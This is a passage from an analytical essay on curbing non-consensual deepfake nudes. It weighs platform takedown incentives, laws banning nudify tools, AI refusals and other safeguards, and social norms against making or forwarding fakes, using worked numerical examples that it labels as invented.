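A platform risks a fine of $53,088 if it leaves an illegal image online, but usually only an annoyed user if it removes a lawful one. Suppose keeping a picture online is worth $1 to the platform and the FTC punishes every mistake. The platform would then save money on average by removing any picture when the chance that the complaint is justified exceeds about 1 in 53,000. The FTC won't catch every mistake, so the real threshold is higher, but a moderator with 48 hours and a long queue still has good reason to delete a picture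 from a topless protest without investigating.

This is the chilling effect that Schauer described, except that the platform removes a user's picture because it fears legal penalties. It could harm the women the law is meant to protect. A vindictive former partner could report a model's own swimwear pictures as non-consensual, and the platform would take them down against her wishes. Penalties for false reports and a quick appeal would reduce this risk. Figures on wrongful removals would show how large the problem is.

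Bans on tools raise a similar problem. In May 2026, Minnesota prohibited anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it. Read literally, the law could make the owner of an ordinary photo editor liable as soon as one user found a way to nudify a picture with it. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls nudify apps bad and thinks people should shun them, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

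The EU ban is narrower. It requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones, and exempts pictures made with consent and nude art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person. Developers may still refuse some lawful requests as a precaution. But most people lose little if a chatbot won't draw a nude of somebody they know, so refusing too often is less worrying than wrongly removing a news photograph.

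### Safeguards compared with withholding photographs

The table compares the main measures on four tests. "Already pictured" means people whose photographs others can already copy or have saved.

| Measure | Share of fakes prevented | Who pays | People already pictured | If others don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding photographs | Unknown; at most those that depend on pictures she controls | The person pictured | Little help once others have copies | Fails if a friend or employer posts her picture |
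| Refusal by AI tools | Unknown; abuse continued on Grok | Developers, and users with lawful requests | Same protection as everyone else | Offenders can move to tools that don't refuse |
| Removal from app stores, search and adverts | Unknown; these routes matter most for newcomers | App stores and platforms | Same protection as everyone else | People who know a site's address can still visit it |
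| Anti-recognition filters | Almost none | The person pictured | None for pictures already posted | Friends' unfiltered pictures remain usable |
| Hash-matching and takedown | Almost none, but they limit spread | Platforms, and victims who must report | Help after someone has posted the fake | Fail on other platforms and in private chats |

No measure has a reliable figure in the first column, so the evidence doesn't show that safeguards already prevent more fakes than caution does. Their clearest advantage is for people whose photos are already online. A 25-year-old can't take back ten years of copied photos, but a tool that refuses to undress people protects her as well as it protects a child who has never been pictured online.

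Their greatest weakness is that offenders can switch tools. Suppose 80% of people who want a fake first try a tool with safeguards, the safeguards block 90% of these attempts, and half of the people they block succeed elsewhere. The share of fakes prevented is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a safeguard that works nine times out of ten may prevent only about a third of fakes. If everyone it blocked found another tool, it would prevent none.

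Even a 36% reduction in expected harm could change what people share. In the imaginary town of 1,000 girls, going private costs each girl £20 a year, and she believes it would cut her expected harm of £50 by 60%, or £30. If safeguards reduce the expected harm to £32, going private would save her only £19.20, so she is slightly better off with a public account. Safeguards therefore don't have to be perfect to make withdrawal unnecessary for many people. But the girls would have to know that the safeguards worked, and a girl who went private because her friends did may stay private as long as they do.

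### What norms could do instead

Social norms might replace safeguards where safeguards don't work. A boy who runs a model on his own computer doesn't face refusals or takedown teams, but his friends might still influence him. Showing off was one of the most common motives given by people who had made fakes, and fakes won't impress friends who are disgusted by them. A norm against making fakes would also protect girls however many photographs they have posted, without requiring them to do anything.

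Legal restrictions already have public support. In a Bitkom survey from April 2026, 80% of people in Germany wanted the law to punish anyone who makes or spreads intimate images without consent. Meadows reports that 84% of British teenagers supported a ban on nudify tools. However, it is harder to tell a friend to delete a picture than to support a ban in a survey.

A norm against forwarding could have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a boy sends a fake to ten people, and each recipient has a 9% chance of sending it to ten others who haven't seen it. On average, each recipient then passes it to 0.9 new people, and the expected number of recipients is

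10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

If disapproval lowers the chance of forwarding from 9% to 5%, each recipient passes the image to 0.5 people on average, and the total audience falls from 100 to 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. The audience shrinks by 80% even though the chance of forwarding falls by less than half. Real friends share many contacts, so the actual numbers would differ, and a single public post could undo the benefit.

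These norms are weakest among the people who most need restraining. ISD found 4chan users admiringly calling the makers of fakes "wizards" and saying that women were "asking for it". Someone who loses his friends' respect can look for approval on 4chan, and someone who makes fakes only for himself may never face disapproval. Norms against offenders are therefore a poor substitute for safeguards, though they could prevent some fakes that safeguards miss. A norm that women should hide their photographs is a worse substitute, because it puts the burden on women and does little for those whose photographs are already online.

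Norms are more convincing as a complement to technical and legal safeguards. A 48-hour removal deadline starts only when somebody reports the fake, and a victim often depends on a classmate to tell her about it. If pupils think they should tell her, she can report the image sooner, and the platform can then remove it and add it to its hash list. Private accounts can also help while safeguards are weak. If safeguards prevent 36% of fakes and caution would prevent 40% of the rest, together they prevent about 62%.

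Critics who call norms a harmful distraction are objecting to norms of caution. They fear that companies and governments will do less if women protect themselves, and that people will blame women who don't. The German evidence gives little support to the first fear. Two thirds of the women in the council's survey said they changed their behaviour online, but 91% also wanted a legal right to fast deletion, so caution had not stopped them from wanting protection.

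The danger of blaming victims is more serious, because telling a victim she should have been more careful is a politer way of saying she was "asking for it." Schools also have limited time. If a teacher spends an assembly telling girls to delete their photos, the boys may conclude that fakes are the girls' problem. The teacher could use the same half hour to tell everyone not to make or forward fakes and to explain how to report them.
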